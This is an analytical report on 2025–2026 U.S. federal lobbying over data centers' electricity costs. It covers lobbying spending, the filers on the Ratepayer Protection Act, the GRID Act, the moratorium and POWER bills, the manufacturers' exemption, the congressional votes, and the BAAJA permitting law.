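The $42.4 million reflects which organizations lobbied on the bill more than how hard they lobbied on it. It averages $848,000 per organization for one quarter, while LegiList's 2025 total averages only about $66,000 per client per quarter. Either most of the organizations that named the bill already spent heavily in Washington, or a few of them spent a great deal.

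Published totals for "AI lobbying" have the same weakness. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* finds that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. It counts the firm's whole fee from any report that contains a keyword such as "GPU," "robotics" or "machine learning," but "data center" isn't one of the keywords. The total also excludes organizations that report their own lobbying, which avoids double counting but leaves out much of what the biggest companies spend.

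*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg Government analysis that found more than $53 million in spending for the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier. That growth rate implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record of $37.2 million at the end of that year. Bloomberg probably changed its method or keywords between the two analyses. The 36 percent growth rate is still usable, but the $37.2 million and $53 million totals aren't comparable.

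Some spending never appears in lobbying disclosures. The defense company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on its AI messaging, but the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so Bloomberg Government found no disclosed fee. A data center developer could buy the same kind of advice without disclosing the fee.

### Comparison with all federal lobbying

Total lobbying spending rose 15.9 percent in 2025, the largest annual increase in LegiList's records, which begin in 2007. Spending in 2026 had reached $4.33 billion with three quarters of reports in, a pace that would put the full year about 8 percent above 2025. Growth in data center lobbying is distinctive only if it clearly exceeds these rates.

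| What grew | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets and Axios: Data Center Coalition's spending | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | +241% |
| Cama: groups lobbying on data centers | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | More than doubled |
| POGO: spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | +61% |
| Oprysko: lobbying firms' AI-related income | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | +36% |
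| LegiList: all federal lobbying spending | 2024 to 2025 | +16% |
| Bloomberg Law: utilities' spending | 2024 to 2025, projected | +14% |
| Digi.no: spending by Google and Microsoft | First half of 2026 against previous years | Roughly flat |

The counts and the spending agree best for new or specialized organizations. The coalition's spending grew about 15 times as fast as lobbying spending in general. The AI companies' spending also stands out, and a busy market doesn't explain its growth in the third quarter of 2026. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports that some lobbying firms had record revenue that quarter while others earned less than before. But the AI companies' spending is weak evidence about data center lobbying because they had so many other reasons to lobby.

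Lobbying counts and spending diverge for utilities and the older technology companies. Utilities were among the most active groups in POLITICO's review, yet their projected spending in 2025 grew slightly more slowly than lobbying spending as a whole. Google lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act in the second quarter of 2026 without markedly increasing its lobbying budget. A company with salaried lobbyists can move them from one subject to another at no extra cost. Spending could therefore stay flat whether these companies did much more work on data centers or only relabeled their existing work.

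Oprysko reports that more than 100 groups hired their first lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, amid fights over data centers, copyright and AI safety. The article doesn't divide them by issue, so it's unclear how many of them are among the groups POLITICO added to its count.

Even if every added group had been new to lobbying, total federal lobbying spending would have risen by only about half a percent. At the average of $66,000 a quarter, 102 new clients would spend about $6.7 million, while all federal lobbying came to about $1.3 billion a quarter in 2025. That increase would be far too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in lobbying on health care, taxes or defense.

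## Who filed and what they asked for

Utilities and manufacturers far outnumbered technology companies in the filings on the Ratepayer Protection Act. Of the 50 organizations that named the bill in the second quarter of 2026, Techstrong classified 22 as utilities, grid operators or electricity associations and 14 as industrial companies or their associations. Eight were data center firms or technology trade groups. The remaining six included energy suppliers, equipment makers and labor, so few, if any, were environmental or consumer groups.

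POLITICO's larger list may well have a different mix. The Ratepayer Protection Act is about electricity rates, so it attracts organizations that sell power or buy a lot of it.

### Utilities and manufacturers

A big new data center gives an investor-owned utility a reason to build more power plants and lines, on which it earns a return. But if the data center never arrives, the utility can be left with stranded costs.

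The utilities' reports are much vaguer. The Edison Electric Institute listed "data center issues generally" in late 2025, according to a review by Larreal and colleagues for NOTUS. Its spokesperson, Jeremy Ortiz, told them that it supports "responsible data center development" and wants to protect the public from cost shifts. American Electric Power lobbied Congress, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly on data centers. It explained that policymakers often ask how large customers affect the grid. Utilities in the Pacific Northwest, Michigan and Ohio also reported lobbying on data centers that quarter, so the issue had already spread well beyond Virginia.

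Customers own electric cooperatives, and towns and cities own municipal utilities, so neither has shareholders to absorb a loss. Local customers pay for an abandoned substation through their bills. The national associations for both want developers to pay, and the cooperatives' association says so most strongly. In *Matheson Applauds President Trump's Focus on Keeping Electricity Reliable and Affordable*, Jim Matheson, who heads the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, wrote that developers "must cover all of the costs of these projects," including power plants and lines. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, used softer language in *America's Electric Companies Partner to Protect Local Families & Small Businesses* (2026), welcoming a White House pledge that large loads would "pay their fair share."

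"Fair share," unlike "all of the costs," allows the argument that a new line also benefits other customers and that they should pay for part of it. But both phrases come from press releases praising the same president, so the associations may disagree less than the wording suggests.

Manufacturers don't want to pay for data centers' power plants, but they also use a lot of electricity, so a rule written for every large electricity user could cover a steel mill or a chemical plant too. Their main aim in lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act was to keep it from applying to them.

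### Technology companies and their suppliers

Technology companies want a lot of power sooner than utilities usually provide it, and predictable rules for connecting to the grid. Techstrong describes them as willing to pay for the equipment they need, but not for upgrades the grid would have needed anyway. *Data centers fight uphill battle on energy messaging* (Cama, 2025) reports that the companies publicly argue they already pay their fair share and can even lower other customers' prices.

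That argument had not persuaded many people by the end of 2025. Nate Mason, a former State Department energy analyst who thinks data centers can benefit the grid, told Cama that the industry's approach was "clearly not working from a communications and lobbying perspective." Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Cama in July 2026 that the builders had not been good at explaining their value to communities.

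Oracle's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 gives a good idea of how many different things "data centers" can mean to one company. It has 14 issue pages, and four of them mention data centers:

- The energy page lists the Ratepayer Protection Act and "power generation for Artificial Intelligence data centers."
- The computer industry page lists data centers in general and President Trump's executive order on faster federal permits for them.
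- The environment page lists AI data centers, and names the Environmental Protection Agency among the bodies that Oracle lobbied.
- The intelligence page is about government cloud purchases and "IT and data center modernization," which probably means selling software and services to federal agencies.

The other ten pages cover subjects such as veterans' health records and export controls. OpenAI's wording in late 2025 was harder to interpret. Larreal and colleagues report that one of its subjects was "data centers and small business competitiveness."

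The Data Center Coalition's report for spring 2026 listed the Ratepayer Protection Act along with permitting, grid connections, taxes, supply chains and the workforce. Techstrong found that the coalition's federal lobbying spending was 284 percent higher than a year earlier. OpenSecrets recorded $125,000 for spring 2025, so that increase would bring the spring 2026 figure to $480,000. This is more than the $420,000 reported for the first quarter of 2026. It is less than the late 2025 total from Larreal and colleagues, which was more than $500,000 but may count some fees twice.

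In late 2025 the coalition also lobbied the White House, the Energy Department and the Office of Management and Budget. Nebius, an AI infrastructure company, hired BGR Group to lobby the White House on data center policy.

Suppliers have a simpler interest, since they sell more if companies build more. Ecolab, which sells cooling and water services, spent more than $400,000 on lobbying in late 2025 and listed "data center water efficiency and energy efficiency" among its subjects. Siemens, which sells automation and fire safety equipment for data centers, spent almost $1 million. Bloom Energy spent $330,000 and in its report mentioned "energy delivery challenges" linked to demand from data centers. Bloom makes fuel cells that produce electricity from natural gas, so the slow grid connections that are a problem for its customers probably don't hurt its own business. American Electric Power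 has a deal to buy up to $2.65 billion worth of the fuel cells.

### Developers, unions and a new coalition

Real estate developers were among the filers in Cama's review, but the article names none. They depend on land, permits and a power connection, and some lease finished data centers to technology companies.

Two data center landlords, Digital Realty and QTS, belong to the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which started in November 2025. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) lists 15 members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, ExxonMobil, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and five power companies: Duke Energy, Entergy, NextEra, PG&E and Pinnacle West. The co-chairs are former senator Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent, and former representative Garret Graves, a Louisiana Republican. The executive director, Brian O. Walsh, is a Republican campaign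 strategist.

The coalition says it aims to "shape the future of AI infrastructure policy," and it stresses American jobs and competition with China. Utilities and technology companies can easily agree on those goals, but they have much less reason to agree on how to divide the cost of a new power plant. The coalition is therefore likely to be more useful for promoting construction than for settling disputes over rates.

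The coalition has also worked outside Washington. E&E News' *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* reports that the lobbying firm Hogan Lovells backs the coalition and that Sinema has become personally involved in local data center disputes, annoying some of the local politicians who must approve the projects. The coalition did not exist in spring 2025, so if it reported lobbying in spring 2026, it would add one group to POLITICO's total even though most of its members already had lobbyists.

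Construction unions want the work that data centers bring. Building trades leaders say their membership is growing faster than they have ever seen, according to Levy (2026) in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. Technology companies are putting millions of dollars into training programs. The unions advocate for data centers in Congress and statehouses, and their members often go to town council meetings to answer complaints, something Levy notes executives rarely do. This gives the industry local support that it would struggle to get by hiring another Washington firm.

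### Environmental and consumer groups

Colman (2026) reports in *'A better way to be relevant'* that the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council, Earthjustice and Food & Water Watch were expanding national campaigns on data centers by July 2026. Much of that work is organizing volunteers and supporting local fights, so federal lobbying reports don't capture it. The issue also helps the groups raise money. Jane Kleeb, who founded the BOLD Alliance to organize landowners against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, told Colman that communities are easier to mobilize against a project than for one.

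Conservative farmers and ranchers often join local fights over data centers because they worry about water and farmland. Households want lower utility bills but have few lobbyists of their own. Many others claim to speak for them, including utilities, cooperatives and the sponsors of nearly every piece of legislation on the subject.

### What changed between late 2025 and mid-2026

The NOTUS review covers October to December 2025, and POLITICO's covers April to June 2026. Reporters at both outlets chose which filings to write about, so the two articles are not matched samples, though some filers appear in both.

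| Filer | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Edison Electric Institute | "Data center issues generally" | Ratepayer Protection Act |
| Google | "Foreign data centers" and the electricity grid | Ratepayer Protection Act |
| Oracle | "Power generation for Artificial Intelligence data centers" | The same phrase, plus the Ratepayer Protection Act |

The clearest change in the filings is that companies went from naming a subject to naming a bill, partly because the bills were new. A bill has specific text that lobbyists can try to change, and the 2026 bills were mostly about making data centers pay for power or supply their own. Companies that had lobbied on how to get more electricity now also had to lobby on the terms for getting it.

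Filers continued to lobby the executive branch. In late 2025 they named the White House and the Energy Department, and by spring 2026 some also named specific federal actions, such as FERC's proposed rules for large loads and the White House pledge.

POLITICO's article also includes unions, developers and environmental groups, while the NOTUS article is almost entirely about companies and their associations. This difference is weaker evidence of change, because NOTUS was writing about businesses that profit from the boom and had little reason to mention anyone else.

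### Three proposals in Congress

Apart from the Ratepayer Protection Act, POLITICO's article describes three proposals that differ greatly in how far they would go.

| Proposal | Data centers covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| GRID Act (S. 3852) | Private sites of 20 megawatts or more | They must use power from outside the grid |
| Moratorium (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) | Sites that run or develop AI at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with high-density racks or liquid cooling | Construction and upgrades stop |
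| POWER Act (H.R. 9019) | Projects that qualify under Trump's executive order on faster permits | The Energy Department reports to Congress every year |

All three bills were still in committee around the end of August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *GRID Act* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) and BillTrack50's *Public Oversight of Water and Energy Reporting Act* (2026). As of December, neither chamber appears to have acted on any of them since. They will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

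### The GRID Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act in February 2026. They argue that data centers with their own power sources can't pass costs on to other customers (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, 2026).

Cama describes it as a requirement for new data centers, but the text, the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), would eventually apply to existing ones too. It would work as follows:

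1. Starting 180 days after the bill becomes law, a company could not build or run a covered data center unless all its energy, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid.
2. A data center already in operation could stay on the grid for up to ten years after enactment, but only with a certificate that it would have to renew every year.
3. The energy secretary would issue the certificate if the data center did not raise other customers' rates, giving priority to households.
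4. A data center that did raise rates could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase.
5. After the ten years, the certificates would no longer be an option, and existing data centers would have to leave the grid as well.

Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. A half-built data center would count as new, even if it already had a contract with a utility.

In the earlier substation example, the data center paid $1 million in the first year and the utility's other customers paid $4 million. If the substation were its only effect on rates, the data center could get a certificate by paying $4 million in credits. Effects on the wholesale market would be much harder to assess. The secretary would have to study each data center's effect on capacity charges and regional prices, but a single 50-megawatt site may hardly change a price that dozens of such sites have raised together,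 so testing them one at a time could miss most of the increase.

Elizabeth Whitney's clients want data centers to join the grid and help pay for it, which the bill would also prevent. A customer that leaves the grid stops paying for existing lines and plants. Utilities would lose sales and new investments, so they have strong reasons to oppose the bill. Technology companies would lose the grid as a backup and have to build their own spare capacity.

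Other filers could gain from the bill. Makers of on-site generators, such as Bloom Energy, would have a captive market. Construction unions would benefit because the bill would require every new power source to be covered by a project labor agreement, a contract that sets pay and working conditions before construction starts. Developers might like the bill less, because it would require companies to disclose land deals for data centers and any related agreements with governments.

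These interests don't show what any filer told Congress. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reports arguments for and against the bill among AI and energy interests. By July the bill had made little progress in Congress, according to Cama.

### The national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, called for a national moratorium on data centers in December 2025 and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill. The Senate version was introduced that day, but PolicySoup lists the House version, H.R. 9442, as introduced on 24 June. Second-quarter reports could therefore cover only six days of lobbying on the House bill under its own number.

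Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, work on AI data centers would stop on the day the bill became law. That includes upgrades to existing sites and projects already under construction. The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more further laws that expressly end it and that guarantee the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
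- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.
- New data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

The first two conditions have nothing to do with electricity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Even a group that cares only about power bills would still be lobbying for or against a very broad AI law.

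The definition would matter to suppliers because liquid cooling is one of the features that would bring a site above 20 megawatts under the halt, even if nobody had shown that the site was used for AI. Unions would get the labor standards they usually ask for, but only after an indefinite stop to their current construction work.

There is little evidence for Cama's claim that lobbying was at least holding off demands for a moratorium. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) said on the day of the announcement that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, and the leaders of both parties had still not endorsed a moratorium by July. The bill would probably have stalled even with much less lobbying against it.

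### Reporting on energy and water

Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, introduced the POWER Act in the House in May 2026. His office's *Rep. Roy Introduces POWER Act to Increase Transparency* (2026) cites drought in Texas and the need for clear information on what data centers consume.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Public Oversight of Water and Energy Reporting Act* (2026) would provide only part of that information. It directs the energy secretary to report to Congress within two years and every year after that. The reports must include how much public water each covered data center uses, what it cost to connect data centers to the grid, who paid that cost, and how many sites generate all their own power. Electricity use is the general subject of the reports, but the bill's list of required details doesn't include how much each site consumes. The bill also doesn't explicitly require companies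 to hand over any data.

Other proposals would put that duty on the companies. A U.S. Senate amendment from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would make operators report energy and water use to their state every year for each site with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more.

The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, has started collecting some energy statistics on data centers, Cama reports, and didn't need Roy's bill to do so. The bill would add water use and connection costs, and would require the reports by law so that a later administration could not simply drop them.

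### Why environmental groups disagree

Food & Water Watch supports a moratorium, while the Sierra Club has not endorsed a national one. Patrick Drupp, the Sierra Club's director of climate policy, told Cama that the group mostly lobbies for more transparency about electricity, water, backup power and noise. It has also supported some Democratic bills, including proposals for emissions standards.

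The two positions overlap on disclosure. The moratorium bill would require public quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy, water, emissions and noise, which is more than Roy's bill would require. The main disagreement is over whether construction should continue while the public learns about data centers' effects.

Supporters of a halt can argue that statistics would arrive too late. Roy's first report could come two years after the bill passed. By then, many more data centers would be running, and people's electricity bills would already include the cost of the power plants that supply them. A group that asks only for information also gives up some of the leverage it would have by threatening to block construction.

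Seeking disclosure first makes sense partly because it could pass. Some members of both parties support it, and the data could later help regulators write emissions or water rules. A national halt has far fewer supporters in Congress, and one tied to the approval of AI products would be much harder to pass than a reporting law. Cama doesn't report why the Sierra Club is holding back, so this explanation is an inference from what it has chosen to lobby on. The groups also cooperate to the extent that both support local campaigns against particular projects.

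### Bills without positions

Most filings name a bill without stating whether the filer supports or opposes it. For example, Cama describes a Food & Water Watch report that mentions a grant program on "data center impact and local capacity." A reader would not guess from that phrase alone that the group wants data center construction to stop.

Defenders of Wildlife named dozens of bills for the same quarter and expressed support for only one thing, a ship communication technology in the homeland security budget. Oracle listed the Ratepayer Protection Act by number and title but did not say which parts it wanted to keep or change. Even a stated position could go out of date within weeks, because a group may support one version of a bill and oppose the next. Evidence of the groups' aims therefore has to come mostly from press releases, interviews and letters, where they have good reason to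 stress their concern for households.

It is hardest to tell whether a company supports a bill when the company comments little in public. An energy company's *Lobbying Report*, which John Hudson signed in April 2026, describes its interest in the GRID Act and another bill as "Provisions related to data centers and electricity." A *Lobbying Report* that Allegra Han signed in July lists the GRID Act among 35 bills. Neither report indicates whether the client wants the GRID Act to pass.

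## Two House bills and who got the changes they wanted

Lobbying reports seldom state a filer's position, but public letters and successive drafts of a bill sometimes reveal it. For two 2026 House bills, the Ratepayer Protection Act and the Protect American AI Act, these documents show what several groups asked for and what they got.

### What the Ratepayer Protection Act would do

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340). The most detailed account of its text is in Shimel's *Who really pays for America's data-center boom?*, the investigation by the trade publisher Techstrong that also counted the filings on the bill.

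The bill would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA), a 1978 law that pushes states to consider ways of reducing energy costs. As introduced, it covered any nonresidential customer signing a new power agreement for at least 100 megawatts of peak demand at one site or campus. The standard has two parts:

- The customer's rates would recover the full extra cost of the power plants, lines and local equipment that the utility adds to serve it.
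- The utility would get a financial guarantee or a contribution from the customer before building any of this.

In the earlier substation example, the first part would charge the data center the whole $5 million a year. The second should protect other customers from the $30 million still outstanding if the data center closed after five years. But the threshold is 100 megawatts, and the large projects in development in Virginia average 62, so many would be exempt unless several buildings on one campus added up to 100.

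State utility commissions, and utilities whose rates no commission sets, would have one year to start considering the standard and two years to finish. A commission could hold its hearings, reject the standard and still comply with the law, and no federal agency could overrule it.

Some of the bill's supporters described it as much stronger than that. Speaker Mike Johnson said in his office's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) that the bill "guarantees" families won't pay for AI infrastructure. Shimel notes that the House Energy and Commerce Committee promised in the headline of its press release that data centers would pay their own way, but wrote in the release's summary that commissions would have to "consider a strategy."

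Even a state that adopted the standard would probably not change wholesale capacity charges. Shimel cites a Reuters report that data centers accounted for about $6.3 billion, nearly 40 percent, of those charges in PJM's latest auction.

### The White House pledge

The bill would write parts of an existing promise into law. In March 2026, the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement with companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to Shimel, the companies promised to:

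- build, bring or buy enough generation to meet their new demand
- pay for the equipment that delivers the power
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states
- keep paying for power and infrastructure that utilities bring online for them, even if they don't use it

In July, the White House widened the pledge to include utilities, developers and governors. By mid-September it had more than 300 signers, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

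On paper, the pledge goes further than the bill, since the companies promise to pay and the bill only asks states to consider requiring them to. But the pledge doesn't set rates. A utility and a data center still have to agree on terms, and a commission could decide that a new line benefits everyone and spread part of its cost across all customers.

The promise to pay for unused equipment may matter most. Shimel cites a Brookings Institution warning that up to half of the large data centers in the announced 2026 pipeline may never be built. A company that abandons a project has a strong incentive to dispute what it owes. Consumer advocates told Reuters that the expanded pledge was a "pinky promise." A state that adopted the bill's standard could bind companies that never signed the pledge or that later backed out of it.

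### Fifty organizations or three dozen

Shimel searched the lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026 for the bill's number and its title, combined the results and removed false matches. That left the 53 filings and 50 organizations described earlier. The filings named 206 lobbyists, of whom 25, or about one in eight, disclosed earlier government jobs. The true share may be higher, because GAO estimates that about a fifth of all reports don't properly disclose such jobs.

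Cama's article in POLITICO put the number at about three dozen companies. POLITICO has not published its search, but much of the gap is probably because Techstrong included trade associations, grid operators and labor groups as well as companies. If 14 of its 50 organizations were not companies, the remaining 36 would match POLITICO's figure. A search for only the bill's number, or only its title, would also find fewer filers. Late reports are a weaker explanation, because Shimel writes that POLITICO's article appeared "this week," so the two counts were only days apart.

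Fifty is a lot for a bill as new as H.R. 9340. It was numbered after H.R. 9019, which dates from May 2026, so it existed for less than two months of the quarter.

### How the manufacturers got out of the bill

According to Shimel, Industrial Energy Consumers of America, a manufacturers' group, wrote to committee leaders five days after the bill was introduced to urge "critical changes." It proposed a replacement definition that would limit the bill to loads driven mainly by information technology equipment. The American Iron and Steel Institute sent a letter opposing the original bill.

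Two days later, the Data Center Coalition endorsed the original. Its president, Josh Levi, said the industry was committed to paying "the full cost" of its energy. The original bill also had the backing of Google and Microsoft.

A substitute version followed on day 12, a week after the manufacturers' letters, according to drafting metadata that Shimel examined. It kept the 100-megawatt threshold but excluded steel mills by covering only facilities that need energy primarily "to operate information technology infrastructure and related systems" for data storage and computing.

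Other reporters confirm most of this. Davidson (2026), in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*, reports that committee leaders narrowed the bill before the markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Davidson also reports that both manufacturers' groups endorsed the change and that Google and Microsoft had backed the earlier version. Roll Call quotes the new definition and reports that the steel institute then dropped its objections.

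Shimel is the only source for the day-by-day timing, but it is consistent with the other known dates. Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress* (2026) describes a 23 June letter that lists H.R. 9340 by number, so day 12 came no later than 5 July. The markup began on 20 July, so somebody had a draft of the narrower bill at least two weeks before the committee took it up.

The Data Center Coalition, whose federal lobbying spending had grown several times over since early 2025, did not get the broad version back. Levi told POLITICO that the changes "single out the data center industry" and leave Americans exposed to the costs of growth in other industries. Shimel describes this as a move from support to opposition, but Levi criticized the amendment without asking anyone to vote against the bill. Google and Microsoft had not publicly changed their positions when Davidson wrote on 22 July.

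Shimel asks why an industry that had promised to pay its full costs would object when the amendment left its own obligation alone. One possible answer is that data centers also pay general rates. Suppose a steel mill needs a $40 million substation just like the data center's, and the state adopts the standard. Under the amended bill, the commission could put the mill's substation into general rates. If the data center buys a fifth of the utility's power and the mill a tenth, the first year's bill for the two substations looks like this:

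| Who pays | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | $5 million | $6 million |
| Steel mill | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Everyone else | Nothing | $3.5 million |

The data center pays $1 million more, and Levi's point about other customers holds too. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), the think tank Center for Data Innovation also called for a rule covering every customer of 100 megawatts or more.

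The amendment exempts steel mills by industry, regardless of the risk of any particular project. Manufacturers can reasonably argue that an established mill is a safer customer than a speculative data center, but a new mill can also fail.

### Did the letters cause the amendment?

The timing is consistent with the manufacturers having influenced the amendment. They asked for a specific change and supplied wording, and within a week of their letters somebody had drafted an amendment that did what they wanted.

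But any of several other reasons could have led the committee to narrow the bill in the same way that month. Quiñones (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation*, that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, wanted to codify the pledge, which technology companies were the first to make. Voters were angry about data centers and had no comparable complaint about steel mills. A member in a close race could also more easily defend a bill that left local factories alone.

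The wording is better evidence than the timing, but it is not conclusive. The manufacturers' definition and the committee's both depend on whether a facility uses its power primarily for information technology, and almost anyone defining a data center would arrive at something similar. An odd phrase or drafting mistake in both texts would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

The steel institute thanked lawmakers for "hearing our concerns and narrowing this bill," which suggests it believed it had influenced the bill, or at least wanted its members to believe so. Trade associations have good reason to claim credit for changes they like, even if they didn't cause them.

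Shimel concludes that the timeline is evidence of influence but not proof of authorship, which seems right. The article lists questions for the committee that can't be answered from lobbying reports, including who drafted the substitute and what meetings took place between the letters and the draft.

The word "consider" was in the bill from the start, because the sponsors put their standard into PURPA, which only requires that standards be considered. Lobbying against the introduced text therefore can't explain this, the bill's main weakness. Someone may have persuaded the sponsors to choose PURPA before they introduced the bill, but comparing drafts can't show that.

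### The objection that the bill protects nobody

More than 200 advocacy groups asked the committee to reject the bill in the letter of 23 June, which Food & Water Watch organized. The signers included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Center for Biological Diversity. POLITICO's "more than 200" lobbying groups are a separate list, and a group can sign a letter without employing a registered lobbyist.

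The letter objected to a package of seven bills, including ones on load forecasting and transmission. It said the package would help utilities accommodate more data centers while "leaving the public and ratepayers exposed" to the harm. Mitch Jones, Food & Water Watch's policy director, called the Ratepayer Protection Act itself a handout to Big Tech that would do nothing to protect people from rising rates.

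This bill on its own is hard to call a "handout." It gives data centers no money and no faster connection, and the worst likely outcome is that states consider the standard and change nothing. The objection is stronger as a political point, since a weak law lets members of Congress tell voters they have dealt with the problem. The letter came before the amendment, so it doesn't address the exemption for manufacturers.

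Evans replied that the bill deliberately avoids a federal mandate and offers states a standard to consider. Castor called it "an important first step." Their approach makes legal sense because states set retail rates. A required hearing could also give consumer advocates a public record to use in states that have ignored the problem.

Outside experts expected the bill to have modest effects. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that it was useful as a bipartisan show of support for what states were already doing, but would have limited direct impact. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, thought it would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way as more states adopt special rates for large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

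Several Democrats on the committee agreed with much of the criticism and voted for the bill anyway. Paul Tonko of New York said, "We are not doing what this moment demands of us." Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, supported both the bill and a national moratorium.

### The votes in the House and Senate

The committee approved the amended bill 52-0 on 21 July, Davidson (2026) reported that day in *House committee approves data center energy bill*. Roll Call later dated the vote to June. The House passed the bill 417-3 on 16 September. Three progressive Democrats voted against it: Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois.

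The vote was lopsided even though the industry's main association had attacked the text. The association may have had little influence, or the industry may have seen no need to fight hard over a bill that would bind nobody until a state acted. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

The election was an obvious reason for members to vote yes. Republicans in close races had pressed their leaders to hold the vote, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). Evans and Castor both faced competitive races.

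The bill then stalled in the Senate. On 17 September, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026) also reports. Heinrich instead offered a bill that would require large customers to pay. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected to that bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

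Husted's side tried again to take up the bill on 30 September and got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted with the Republicans. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless," and John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win before the election. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes Husted telling the Senate, "No other options remain."

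Another option appeared that same day.

### The permitting law that passed instead

Heinrich and three other senators announced a deal on 30 September to speed up federal permits for energy projects, according to *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (Daly, 2026). The deal included mandatory cost rules for data centers. The Senate passed the resulting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), 62-33 on 19 November. The House passed it 249-176 on 1 December, and President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

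BAAJA runs to nearly 500 pages, and most of it concerns permits and environmental reviews. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover the costs of their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Heinrich's office, citing a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that large data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under previous policy. Heinrich was promoting the bill, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

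| Measure | Who it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | Companies that sign | They promise to pay |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, as introduced | New loads of 100 megawatts or more in any industry | States must consider making them pay |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, as the House passed it | New computing loads of 100 megawatts or more | States must consider making them pay |
| BAAJA | Large data centers | Federal regulators must make them pay |

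The new law shows that Congress could impose a mandate by using federal authority over interstate transmission, which weakens part of the sponsors' defense of the word "consider." The Democrats who blocked the weaker bill got much of what they had asked for within 11 weeks.

The manufacturers seem to have kept their exemption too. Heinrich's summer bill would have covered AI companies "and other large-load customers," according to Roll Call. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports that the new law assigns transmission costs to "computational-load customers." If the rule covers only those customers, steel mills avoided a mandate that would have cost them much more than a hearing before a state commission.

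The law is more mixed for data center companies. They face a binding cost rule, but the law should also speed up construction of the power plants and lines they need quickly. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it a major boost for the AI boom.

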